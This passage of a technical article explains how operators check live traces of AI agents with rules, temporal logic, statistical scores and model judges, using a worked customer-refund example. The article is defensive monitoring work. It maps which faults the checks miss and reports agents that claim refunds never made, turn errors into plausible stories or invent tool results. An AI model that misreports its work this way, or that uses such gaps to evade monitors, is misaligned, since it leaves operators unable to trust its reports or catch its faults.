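# Continuous checks on the live traces of AI agents: tool-call patterns, latency and cost, model judges and sampling

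## What an agent trace records and how it is checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model can take actions as well as write text. The model receives a request and a list of tools, such as a database search or a payment function. When the model's response contains a tool call, the surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Agents now write software, analyse data and serve customers. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. In those figures, agents' use of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) rose about fourteenfold between February and August 2026, to nearly five times people's use.

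Every run of an agent leaves a trace, a record of the messages, tool calls and their results, timings and token counts. Operators have far too many traces to read, so they check them automatically. A check on traces from real use is called an online check, whether it runs while the agent is working or hours later.

### One refund, step by step

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated customer-support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must first identify the customer, then find the order and the refund policy that applies to it. It may pay a refund only after an eligibility check, and only the amount authorised by that check. If the customer is not eligible, the agent escalates the case instead. Its reply may state only what the tool results support. The table shows one run under this procedure, in which the agent is asked to handle a refund for ana@example.com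 on order A-1042. The customer details, token counts and timings are made up.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Tokens in / out | Seconds | What a check can compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_customer` (ana@example.com) | Customer C-77 | 900 / 40 | 1.4 | The email address appears in the request |
| 2 | `lookup_order` (A-1042) | Desk lamp, EUR 120.00, bought 9 days ago by C-77 | 1,000 / 40 | 1.3 | The buyer is the customer from step 1 |
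| 3 | `get_policy` (desk lamp) | 30-day window, 10% restocking fee | 1,120 / 35 | 1.2 | The item is the one from step 2 |
| 4 | `check_eligibility` (A-1042) | Eligible for EUR 108.00 | 1,230 / 40 | 1.5 | The check comes before any payment |
| 5 | `issue_refund` (A-1042, EUR 108.00) | Refund issued | 1,320 / 45 | 2.1 | The amount equals the one from step 4 |
| 6 | `reply` (refund of EUR 108.00 confirmed) | Message sent | 1,410 / 80 | 1.9 | Steps 1 to 5 support every statement |

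The request and the whole table make up one trace. Each row is a step, which consists of one model call and the tool calls it produces. A span is a single timed operation. Each row here contains two spans, one for the model call and one for the tool execution, and the run as a whole has its own span, which brings the total to thirteen. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of steps, considered as behaviour. If the customer writes again the next day to ask when the money will arrive, and the agent still has the earlier exchange in its context, a second trace begins within the same session.

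Real traces are more complicated than the example. An agent may start helper agents, which makes the sequence branch into a tree. In a month of data from a production system, Zheng and Yang found that consecutive requests in one workflow can be hours or days apart, and that the longest sessions last weeks. Traces also contain a lot of repetition. Each model call in the example includes the earlier messages again, so the six calls process 6,980 input tokens in total, although the last call has only 1,410 in its context.

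An operator can learn little from the reply alone about the steps before it. Suppose the agent skips step 4, works out the fee from the policy and refunds EUR 108.00. The refund tool in Mohammadi's desk would accept this, because it checks only that the order exists and has not already been refunded, and that the amount is positive and within the order total. The customer receives the right sum and the same message. This is a silent fault, an error in the process that leaves the required end state intact. A refund of the full EUR 120.00 would be a loud fault, because the end state would be wrong even if the reply mentioned EUR 108.00.

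### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record

A check can only use what the trace contains. For a long time, every agent framework had its own names for the same trace fields. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, the measurements software emits about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI give each field a fixed name and meaning.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a span for a whole agent run, which records the agent's name and version, the model, and a conversation identifier that links the traces of one session. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provide fields for a tool execution, including the tool's name, the call's identifier, the arguments, the result and the type of any error. The full field list, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, adds counts of input,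 output, cached input and reasoning tokens, and the wait for the first chunk of a streamed response. It also has fields for a check's result: the name of the measure, a numerical score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation.

The conventions require very little of this. For a tool execution, they require only the kind of operation and, if it failed, an error type. They recommend recording the tool's name and let the operator decide whether to record arguments and results. A trace can therefore follow the conventions fully and still lack the refund amount.

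The conventions are also unfinished. In June, Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's general conventions had moved everything on generative AI to a separate repository. The software vendor TrueFoundry notes that the conventions are labelled "Development" in the new repository, and advises readers to treat examples in older articles as tied to a particular version. Some names have already changed. For example, the field for input tokens was renamed from `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` to `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. Code that looks for only one of these names will find nothing in some traces, and a poorly written cost check will then count the missing value as zero.

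Adoption has begun without a stable version. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude Platform in public beta in October 2026. For frameworks without such support, someone has to write the recording code, which takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which agents write that code, a tool called Weaver checks the telemetry it produces, and engineers review the result.

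### The privacy of trace content

The most useful fields for a check are usually the most sensitive ones. A refund trace contains an email address and a purchase history, and a customer may type anything into the request. OpenTelemetry therefore tells the makers of recording software to leave out instructions, user messages and model outputs unless the operator opts in. It cites privacy law, the cost of storing such large texts, and the need to give one group of people access to operational data and another access to user data.

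An operator who wants the content has two options under the conventions. The recording software can write it directly onto the spans, which suits test environments and other settings where volume is manageable and the storage complies with privacy rules. Or the operator can keep the content in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for production systems with sensitive data or high volume.

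Many checks are still possible without content if the software records the tool names. The refund trace would still show which tools ran and in what order, how long each took, how many tokens the model used and which calls failed. A check could catch a refund with no eligibility call before it, but could not determine whether the eligibility call returned a yes, whether the refund matched the authorised sum, or whether the reply was true.

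As a middle option, OpenTelemetry allows for a hook, which is the operator's own code that receives the messages inside the application and can alter them before export. This code could remove email addresses, or compare the two amounts and export only the result. A model judge's written explanation needs the same protection as the messages, since it may quote them.

### From capture to human review

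Once traces exist, the checking of them follows much the same route whatever the check:

1. Capture: the agent's software emits spans, and a collecting service assembles them into traces. Where session identifiers are missing, the service has to infer from shared context which requests belong together.
2. Selection: a filter passes traces to each check. A cheap check may receive all of them and an expensive one a sample.
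3. Check: a program or a model examines the trace and returns a score or a verdict.
4. Storage of the score: the result goes back to the trace it concerns. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* define a record for this purpose, attached where possible to the span under evaluation. The record has an error field for checks that themselves failed, so that an operator need not mistake a crashed check for a pass.
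5. Aggregation: the system combines scores over time, for instance into the daily share of refund traces without an eligibility check, separately for each version of the agent.
6. Alert: when such a figure crosses a limit, or a single trace contains something grave enough, the system notifies a person.
7. Human review: the person reads the traces behind the alert and decides whether the agent, the check or neither needs a correction.

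The checks come in four kinds. Rules test a trace against explicit conditions, such as requiring an eligibility check before every refund. Statistical methods flag anything in a trace that falls outside the baseline, the normal range estimated from earlier traces. Efficiency measures track how long a task takes and how much it costs. A model judge is a second language model that reads all or part of the trace and returns a score or verdict.

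The speed of a check largely determines how an operator can use it. Mohammadi measured almost no running time for a set of eight rules, 3.5 seconds per trace for a model judge given only the request and the reply, and 10.4 seconds for the same model with instructions to check every step. A rule can run after the model calls for a refund but before the call is executed, and block the payment. A ten-second judgement at the same point would roughly double the length of the run in the table, which may be acceptable before a large payment but hardly before a lookup.

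Some faults, such as an agent stopping too early or never replying, can be established only after the run ends. Total cost is also final only at the end, although a running limit can stop an agent that has already spent too much. Long runs need a judgement that the system updates as new actions arrive, because a sequence of actions can be unsafe even when each one looks acceptable alone. Zheng and Yang report that OpenAI observed this in long-running agents and began to monitor the whole trajectory as it developed.

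A check that fires during the run also allows repair, though repair can't recover money that has already left the account. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) suggests asking the agent to reflect on its error, restarting from the faulty step with corrected context, or injecting guidance into the run.

### How live traffic differs from tests before release

Before releasing an agent that handles refunds, a developer can test it against an outcome decided in advance, but a live request has no predetermined outcome to check against. The agent's own account is a poor substitute. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that reported an updated reservation and a $686 refund when the database recorded neither. Huo and colleagues point out that the same request can also lead to different but equally acceptable responses, so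 comparing each run with a single stored reply would fail sound runs. Tests before release have the same problem, but the developer can choose tasks with a definite end state.

The mix of tasks and faults is unknown too. Mohammadi's main test set contained six types of fault in equal numbers, each inserted into a correct run. When a language model drove the agent through 60 cases instead, 13 went wrong in ways that the rules or the outcome check could detect. All 13 were early stops in cases that called for escalation. They were all ten cases in which someone had already refunded the order and three of the ten in which the order belonged to another customer. The automatic labels could not detect two of the six fault types, so the true mix may have been wider. Still, a team that had tuned its checks on the equal mix would have prepared for the wrong mix of faults.

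Other failures are too rare, or too dependent on the surroundings, to appear in tests at all. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a personal-assistant agent that had been in continuous service since March 2026, with 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of parts of the code) and 827 governance checks (conditions the system must satisfy). The system still failed silently, and in some incidents the language model turned an error message into a fluent, plausible story for the user. An audit of 15 incidents found that the governance checks had prevented none of them, but blocked 87% of regressions, the return of faults already known. This is one system and a small number of incidents, but it suggests using checks on live traces to discover new faults and tests before release to keep those faults from coming back.

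Live traces are also useful for checking performance, because delays and costs depend on real workloads, which test environments rarely have. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8% of tests concerned security, performance, resilience and similar properties.

### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

A check's recall is the share of faulty traces that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound traces that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged traces that are faulty. The base rate is the share of all traces that are faulty. The table is for 20,000 traces with a base rate of 5%. It uses the recall and false-alarm rate that Mohammadi measured for the reply-only judge, which saw only the request and the final reply.

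| | Faulty traces | Sound traces | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 613 | 6,270 | 6,883 |
| Not flagged | 387 | 12,730 | 13,117 |
| All | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

Recall is 613 out of 1,000, or 61.3%, and the false-alarm rate is 6,270 out of 19,000, or 33%. Precision is 613 out of 6,883, which is about 9%. A reviewer would open eleven flagged traces to find one real fault. In general:

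precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

In Mohammadi's own test set, where 300 of the 400 traces were faulty, the same judge had a precision of 85%. The two figures differ only because the base rate of faults differs. If 1% of traces were faulty, precision would fall below 2%. Precision measured on a test set full of faults is therefore almost useless for predicting precision in live use.

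When faults are rare, a judge's precision can remain uncertain even after a very good test result. The judge instructed to check every step raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs, but a test of that size cannot rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that, at that rate, if 5% of runs are faulty, the judge's precision (the share of flagged runs that are actually faulty) could be as low as 55%.

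The formula also assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same in live traffic, but they may change. The reply-only judge flagged 13 of 17 sound full-price refunds, but none of the 50 sound runs that ended in escalation because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. A desk that handles mostly full-price refunds would therefore get far more false alarms than the judge's average false-alarm rate suggests.

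Precision is easier to measure than recall in production because reviewers already read the flagged traces. Measuring recall requires someone to look for faults in the traces that the check passed. With the counts in the table, a reviewer who read 100 of these passed traces at random would expect to find about three with faults.

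## Rules for the order and arguments of tool calls

Ordinary code can test a rule without a model, and it gives the same result every time. Some rules apply to a single call, such as the type of its arguments, while others apply to when a call happens in the run.

### What the rules can test

The simplest rule compares a call's arguments with the tool's schema, the machine-readable description of the parameters it accepts. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, which documents the checks built into its Foundry platform, lists six criteria for correct tool input. Four of them need little more than the schema: each argument has the right type and format, all required parameters are present, and there are no unexpected ones. Microsoft uses a model judge for all six, but code can check these four. Such a test rejects a refund call with the amount "one hundred and eight", but it accepts a refund of EUR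 120.00 even if the eligibility check authorised a different amount.

Microsoft's criteria also include groundedness, which means that an argument's value appears in the request or in an earlier tool result. If an item code appears nowhere earlier, the model has probably invented it. But agents also compute values for good reasons, for instance when they turn "next Friday" into a date or add two prices. A checker therefore has to allow for different formats and some arithmetic, and the more it allows, the more invented values will match by accident. A grounded value can also be wrong. Refunding the full price of EUR 120.00 would be a mistake, but the amount is grounded because it appears in the order lookup.

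Order rules require one tool call to come before another. They work better if they also depend on the earlier call's result, since an agent should not issue a refund after an eligibility check that returned "no".

A rule can forbid a call outright or only in certain circumstances, such as a refund when the order has already been refunded. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) write some prohibitions as forbidden transitions, each with a starting tool, a following tool and a reason. In one of their airline examples, the agent may not go from sending a compensation certificate to cancelling a reservation, because verification has to come before the refund.

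It makes sense to set stricter limits on repeated calls for tools that change something, because a second payment loses money while a second order lookup only wastes a few tokens. It also makes sense to count only successful calls, since retrying a failed call is often right.

Finally, a rule can require a final action: a refund or an escalation, followed by a reply.

### A checker that reads the trace once

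Mohammadi's checker applies eight rules in a single pass over the trace. In simplified form:

```
pool     = {email and order number from the request}
customer = none     # customer the agent has verified
orders   = {}       # order number -> lookup result
approved = {}       # order number -> authorised amount
refunded = {}       # orders already refunded

for each step (tool, arguments, result):

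    for each traced argument value v:
        if v is not in pool:          report "ungrounded argument"

    if tool is check_eligibility and order is not in orders:
        report "eligibility check without order lookup"

    if tool is issue_refund:
        if order is not in approved:  report "refund without approval"
        else if amount differs from approved[order] by 0.01 or more:
                                      report "wrong amount"
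        if buyer of order is not customer:
                                      report "wrong customer"
        if order is in refunded:      report "already refunded"

    if the call succeeded:
        add every single value in result to pool
        update customer, orders, approved and refunded

after the last step:
    if there is not exactly one reply, in last place:
                                      report "reply missing or misplaced"
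    if there is no refund and no escalation:
                                      report "no final action"
```

The checker tests each call before adding its result to the pool, so a call's own result cannot ground its arguments. Failed calls add nothing to the pool. The checker does not trace the reason for an escalation or the text of a reply, because the agent is supposed to write those itself.

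In the refund trace, the pool starts with ana@example.com and A-1042. The order lookup adds the desk lamp and EUR 120.00, and the eligibility check adds EUR 108.00. The amount in the refund call is in the pool and equals the approved amount, so the checker reports no violations. If the agent skips the eligibility check and calculates EUR 108.00 from the restocking fee, the checker reports two violations, an ungrounded argument and a refund without approval.

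A live checker also needs a third verdict besides pass and fail. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) warn in *AuditKIT* that software may treat an unrecorded field as empty, and so count missing evidence as a failure. Their evaluation library marks such cases as unscored. The amount rule should likewise return "unknown" on traces without arguments and results.

### Six injected faults

Mohammadi tested the checker on runs with known faults. A fixed script produced correct runs of six steps each. A second program then changed one step of a run and replayed the altered calls in a fresh copy of the support desk, so that the tool results matched the new calls. This gave 400 runs, 100 correct and 300 with one fault each. The labels are exact and required no human judgement.

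| Fault | Change to the correct run | Silent or loud | Caught by the eight rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of the policy | Silent | 0 of 50 |
| Invented argument | Asks for the policy of a non-existent item | Silent | 50 of 50 |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without an eligibility check | Silent if the full price is due, loud if a fee applies | 50 of 50 |
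| Ignored result | Refunds the full price although the check authorised less | Loud | 50 of 50 |
| Early stop | Ends with a holding message, without refund or escalation | Loud | 50 of 50 |
| Unsupported claim | Adds an invented promise to the reply | Silent | 0 of 50 |

The rules caught all 125 loud faults but only 75 of the 175 silent ones. They missed two types of silent fault entirely, because no rule requires the agent to read the policy and no rule checks the wording of the reply, so the agent can promise a courier that nobody has ordered. The checker raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs, but this was guaranteed because the script that produced those runs follows every rule by design.

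Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that requires the script's whole sequence: customer, order, policy, eligibility, one refund or escalation, and reply. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults, again without flagging a correct run. But of the 60 runs in which a language model drove the agent, the original checker had passed 47, and the ninth rule flagged 27 of those. In 25 runs the agent escalated more than once, in 17 it escalated without an eligibility check, and in 2 it looked up the customer twice (some runs did more than one of these). A version that tolerates extra calls still flagged the 17 runs without an eligibility check.

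Those 17 runs may not be faulty. The written procedure requires an eligibility check before any money moves, and an escalation moves none. But the request was to confirm eligibility and then either refund or escalate. Repeated escalations are also ambiguous, since they might fill a queue with duplicates or do no harm. An operator has to decide whether these cases are faults before turning on the rule. Otherwise, more than half of the runs that now pass could be sent to a reviewer.

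The ninth rule accepts one good sequence of tool calls and flags any departure from it. That works for scripted runs, which all follow the same sequence. For real agents, it is safer to require only what every acceptable sequence must contain. For example, a rule that the agent must read the policy before any refund would catch the wrong-tool faults in runs that end in a refund, without flagging escalations.

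### Comparison with a reference trajectory

The same problem affects a common test for agents, which compares each run with a reference trajectory, a stored list of the calls a good run makes. Microsoft offers three versions. An exact match requires the same calls in the same order. An in-order match allows extra calls between them. An any-order match requires only that all the reference calls appear in the run.

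Microsoft also reports precision and recall over calls, which are different from the precision and recall of a check:

call precision = matched calls ÷ calls the agent made

call recall = matched calls ÷ calls in the reference

The next table shows these measures for four variants of the refund run, with the original six calls as the reference. Two calls match if they use the same tool with the same arguments.

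| Variant | Exact | In order | Any order | Call precision | Call recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extra order lookup | Fail | Pass | Pass | 6/7 | 6/6 |
| Order lookup before customer lookup | Fail | Fail | Pass | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Refund before eligibility check | Fail | Fail | Pass | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Second order lookup instead of policy | Fail | Fail | Fail | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Looking up the order before the customer is harmless, because both calls only read data and take their arguments from the request. Paying before the eligibility check is a serious breach, yet the two runs get the same scores on every measure.

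Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another, has a similar weakness. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a version for training in which an added, missing or replaced call adds 1 to the distance, and a call with the right tool but different arguments adds 0.5. A run that refunds EUR 120.00 instead of EUR 108.00 is therefore closer to the reference than a run with one unnecessary lookup.

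The way an evaluation tool pairs the agent's calls with reference calls can also distort the scores. Arora and colleagues found that several tools take the first match they find, which can use up a reference call and leave a later call unmatched. AuditKIT instead searches for the pairing with the most matches, and it lets a reference contain several valid routes. Arora and colleagues say these scores measure adherence to the reference and do not establish that the agent completed the task.

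Live traffic rarely has a reference to compare against, because nobody knows the requests in advance. Microsoft recommends its comparison for optimising workflows and for regression tests, where the same tasks recur. Listing all the valid routes is also hard. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that independent read-only calls can come in different orders, and that a parameter such as the maximum number of results can vary between equally good runs. *DynSTEER* (2026) makes the same objection to evaluators that rely on a single path.

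References are often wrong even in benchmarks, where their makers had time to prepare them. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 tasks from four families of tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the automatic verdict on 92 (18.5%). The causes included incorrect reference answers and the rejection of valid alternative paths. Some of these benchmarks use model judges, so the figure is not an error rate for reference matching alone. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) reports that the stored call sequence contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, most often with a different product, number of forecast days or set of tools.

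A model can write a reference plan for each request as it arrives. AgentPex, a program by Sharma and colleagues, predicts this plan from the task, the agent's instructions and the available tools. In their example, an airline customer has seven reservations and wants the duplicates cancelled. The agent cancelled the right two and got a perfect benchmark score, but AgentPex flagged it because it had not fetched the reservations again to confirm the cancellations, as the plan specified. Sharma and colleagues defend that step on the grounds that tool calls can fail silently. The check is no longer deterministic, though, because a model writes the plan and a model judge applies it.

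### Rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events. Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL adapts it to agent traces, in which each call has a tool name, arguments, a result and a position. A rule combines conditions on these fields with operators such as G ("at every step from here on"), F ("at this step or a later one") and W ("weak until"). The formula `a W b` is true if `a` holds at every step before `b` first holds, or at every step of the run if `b` never does.

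The rule that a refund needs prior approval then becomes:

```
(not refund) W approved
```

Here `refund` is true at a step that calls `issue_refund`, and `approved` is true at a step where `check_eligibility` returns a yes. On the refund trace, the conditions have these values:

| Step | Tool | `refund` | `approved` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_customer` | false | false |
| 2 | `lookup_order` | false | false |
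| 3 | `get_policy` | false | false |
| 4 | `check_eligibility` | false | true |
| 5 | `issue_refund` | true | false |
| 6 | `reply` | false | false |

`approved` first becomes true at step 4, and `refund` is false at steps 1 to 3, so the trace satisfies the formula. If the agent skips the eligibility check, `approved` never becomes true, so `refund` must stay false throughout and the refund call violates the formula. A run that ends in an escalation contains no refund, so it satisfies the formula even without an eligibility check.

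AgentLTL's ready-made condition `Before(check_eligibility, issue_refund)` resembles the formula above, but it is false whenever either tool is missing from the trace, so it would flag every correct escalation. The formula has a gap too, since approval for one order would permit a refund on another. A quantifier can close this gap by repeating the rule for each order number in the trace.

The logic also shows which rules can be used to block a call. An unapproved refund breaks the approval rule whatever happens afterwards, so the software can stop the payment as soon as the agent proposes the refund. A rule such as "F reply", which requires a reply at some point, can still be satisfied until the run ends, so it can't be used to block a call.

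To summarise a run, AgentLTL gives each rule a weight and computes a compliance score:

compliance = 1 − (weight of violated rules ÷ weight of all rules)

The score is useful for training and for comparing models. In live use it could hide a serious fault, because with ten equally weighted rules, a run that pays without approval but breaks no other rule still scores 0.9. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) criticises scores that let good behaviour elsewhere make up for such a violation, and adds "integrity gates" that a run must pass to count as a success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that Cao and colleagues found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the successful runs they examined on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

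### What AgentLTL measured

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on tasks with a prescribed procedure and simple arithmetic tools. Every model did worst on order. Depending on the model, the rule for the complete sequence held in 11 to 69% of checks, while the rules on the number of calls held in 86 to 98%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94% of runs but satisfied the sequence rule in only 15%. Some of these violations came from parallel calls that the procedure listed one after another. Each rule set came from a single correct trace, so part of the result may again be agents taking a different but workable route.

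They also used the rules to block calls during the run. In one setting, the software blocked a violating call and warned the agent, which could override the block by making the same call again. Compliance rose in five of the seven models. The share of correct answers rose by two percentage points on average because of large gains in two models, but it fell in the other five, including a drop from 94% to 71% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and gave the lowest compliance of all settings in three models. Operators therefore have good reason to run a new rule in logging mode first, and to block only calls whose harm is hard to undo.

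A separate experiment compared a rule with a model judge. Agents answered questions about where a function or class was defined in 16 Python repositories. The rule required every file path, function and identifier in the answer to appear in a file the agent had opened. The judge read the whole trace and decided whether the trace supported every claim in the answer. Over 1,917 traces, the rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge accepted 6.4%.

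The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of traces. Both rejected most answers, so two methods that accepted answers at random at the same rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.09. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient, but their figures do not fit this. If every answer accepted by the judge had also passed the rule, the two would have agreed on about 85% of traces. The actual agreement implies that roughly six in ten of the answers accepted by the judge failed the rule.

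The rule also passes some unhelpful or wrong answers. An answer of "I don't know" passes automatically because it contains no names to check. When agents were instructed to state only what they had read, such refusals made up 92% of the passing answers from the larger Qwen model. An answer that gives the wrong file also passes, as long as the agent opened that file.

A temporal rule also depends on how complete the recorded history is. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied such rules to existing collections of agent trajectories, which rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. Without a record of approvals, a rule against unapproved transfers can do little more than flag every transfer.

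Elkoussy and Perez expect experts in the relevant field to write the rules. AgentPex shortens this work by extracting rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. For the airline agent, it produced 36 rules on the order of actions and 68 on the agent's output, including a ban on subjective comments. An operator could then discard the trivial rules and turn the important ones into code.

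### Well-formed arguments with wrong values

Gurram's study, first released in April 2026 and since re-analysed, measured what happens when a tool executes a valid but wrong argument. Seven models attempted the same tasks twice, with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In the second run, a program changed one argument of the first tool call just before execution. If it changed London to Manchester, for example, the agent received the weather for Manchester and carried on.

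Except for the shared calendar, the tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so Gurram could work out what a correct run should find. A scoring program checked each run against this, comparing the tools called, the arguments executed, the resulting state and the values in the answer. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong runs rose from 52.4% in the unaltered runs to 74.5% in the altered ones. Many agents never executed a valid call, so the altered argument had no effect. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and none failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

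In 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. The scoring program automatically counts such runs as wrong, but in 135 of them the answer also contained values that the correct results did not support. The models are old, and the software around them did not give them the parameter schemas, so the size of the effect may be different for current agents.

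Scoring only the output made most of this effect disappear. On the same pairs, a panel of three model judges that compared each answer with a stored reference text found an increase of 2.5 percentage points, which could be chance. A text-matching test found a decrease of 3.2 points. The main problem was that the reference texts described the task, as in "Event deleted", but did not contain the correct values. The judges marked about two thirds of the answers wrong with or without the alteration, and an answer about Manchester could share enough words with the reference to pass the text match. Gurram's first analysis relied on these judges and put the effect at 3.4 points.

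The choice of scoring also changed the ranking of models. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% on the text match and 5.6% with the scoring program. It executed no tool in 94% of its unaltered runs, and in about half of them it made up a result. It also seemed unaffected by altered arguments, because it rarely made a call that could be altered. Three human annotators agreed closely with one another, but they had the same reference texts. In 18 cases their majority verdict differed from the program's, and the correct tool results supported the program in 16 and the annotators in none.

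Schema validation cannot catch an altered argument of this kind. Gurram also tested a rule-based monitor that stops a run at the second validation or tool error. It fired on 3.2% of altered runs and 3.5% of unaltered ones. A grounding rule would flag Manchester because the city does not appear in the request. In Gurram's replay, such a rule separated the two groups, though partly because the experiment replaced values taken from the request. The rule would miss the error if the request named both cities and the agent chose the wrong one.

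The monitor took about 7 microseconds per trace, which is fast enough to run such rules on every trace. Careless matching is a bigger risk. Another of the monitor's rules rejected any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result, but its pattern also matched list numbering and parts of dates.

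## Statistical detection of unusual tool-call patterns

Statistical methods compare traces with earlier ones, so they can catch faults that nobody thought to write a rule for. An operator can use them to check whether one trace is unusual or whether the traces as a whole have changed. Either can happen without the other. If an agent starts to escalate 40% of refund requests instead of 28%, each of those traces may look ordinary, because escalations were always common. And one bizarre trace among 20,000 hardly changes any average.

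### Scoring one trace against past traces

A simple method looks at each tool call in a trace and asks how often it followed the previous call in the past. The software counts the pairs of consecutive calls in earlier traces and converts the counts into transition probabilities:

P(next tool | current tool) = times the next tool followed the current one ÷ times the current tool occurred

Suppose past traces from the refund desk gave the probabilities below. The numbers are made up, and the table leaves out some rare transitions.

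| Current tool | Next tool and its probability |
|---|---|
| (start of run) | `get_customer` 0.95, `lookup_order` 0.04 |
| `get_customer` | `lookup_order` 0.96, `get_policy` 0.02 |
| `lookup_order` | `get_policy` 0.90, `get_customer` 0.03 |
| `get_policy` | `check_eligibility` 0.95, `issue_refund` 0.01 |
| `check_eligibility` | `issue_refund` 0.70, `escalate` 0.28 |
| `issue_refund` | `reply` 0.98 |
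| `reply` | (end of run) 0.99 |

The score of a new trace is the average negative logarithm of its transition probabilities:

score = −(ln P₁ + ln P₂ + … + ln Pₙ) ÷ n

A transition with probability 0.95 adds 0.05 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The correct refund run has seven transitions, including the start and the end, and they add up to 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.11 + 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.64. Its score is 0.64 ÷ 7 = 0.09. The next table compares it with three variants.

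| Run | Transitions | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run | 7 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Refund of EUR 120.00 instead of EUR 108.00 | 7 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Refund without an eligibility check | 6 | 4.83 | 0.81 |
| Order lookup before customer lookup | 7 | 11.08 | 1.58 |

The method picks out the missing eligibility check, although nobody wrote a rule for it. But the harmless reordering scores about twice as high, because swapping two calls creates three rare transitions. The wrong amount doesn't affect the score, because the method ignores arguments.

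A transition that never occurred before has an estimated probability of zero, which would make the score infinite, so implementations usually add a small number to every count. Splitting each tool into "succeeded" and "failed" makes the score more informative, because it separates a refund after a failed eligibility check from a refund after a successful one. The score still depends only on pairs of consecutive calls. If the agent checks eligibility, looks up the order again and then pays, the score includes the rare step from lookup to payment but does not reflect the earlier approval.

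### Unusual runs without a fault

In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested simple detectors on 30 synthetic traces with 48 inserted faults. The detectors found every fault and raised no false alarms on clean traces. On real workloads, however, the threshold for a flood of tool calls also flagged runs where heavy tool use was justified. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore treat the perfect score as evidence that the code works as intended and draw no conclusion from it about real use.

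Setting a separate limit on tool calls for each type of task helps, because forty calls would be strange for a refund but normal for a search through a large code repository. Some refunds are complicated, though, and an agent that handles one of these well will still produce an unusual trace.

Faults can also be common enough to look normal. In Mohammadi's simulation, runs stopped early whenever someone had already refunded the order. Against a baseline estimated from those runs, an early stop would look normal in such cases and a correct escalation would look unusual.

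The threshold limits how many faulty traces the score can find. Suppose an operator flags every trace that scores above 99% of past traces. If new traces score like past ones, that flags about 200 of 20,000 new traces, whether or not those 200 contain faults. If 5% of the new traces are faulty, there are 1,000 to find, so recall cannot exceed 20% even if every flag is right. A lower threshold raises the maximum recall but sends more sound traces to the reviewers. The score is most useful for deciding which traces a person or a slower check should read first.

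### Detectors trained on faulty runs

Another approach is to train a detector on examples of faults. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from 34,436 sound runs in AgentBank, a collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and tasks in simulated physical environments. They inserted a fault at a chosen step and had a language model write the rest of the run as if the fault were part of it, so they knew the exact position of every fault without manual labelling.

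The faults are of three types in roughly equal numbers:

- failures, such as flawed reasoning or an invalid parameter
- waste, such as loops and detours that leave the result intact
- unwarranted continuation, where the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished

The resulting dataset contains 63,484 runs, half of them faulty. Human reviewers checked 500 and agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% and with its position in 94.5%.

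Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, to read a run and report whether it is anomalous and where it first went wrong. They compared this detector, TrajAD, with four small models that were given only instructions. They tested on the tenth of the data they had kept out of training.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Fault located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
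| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
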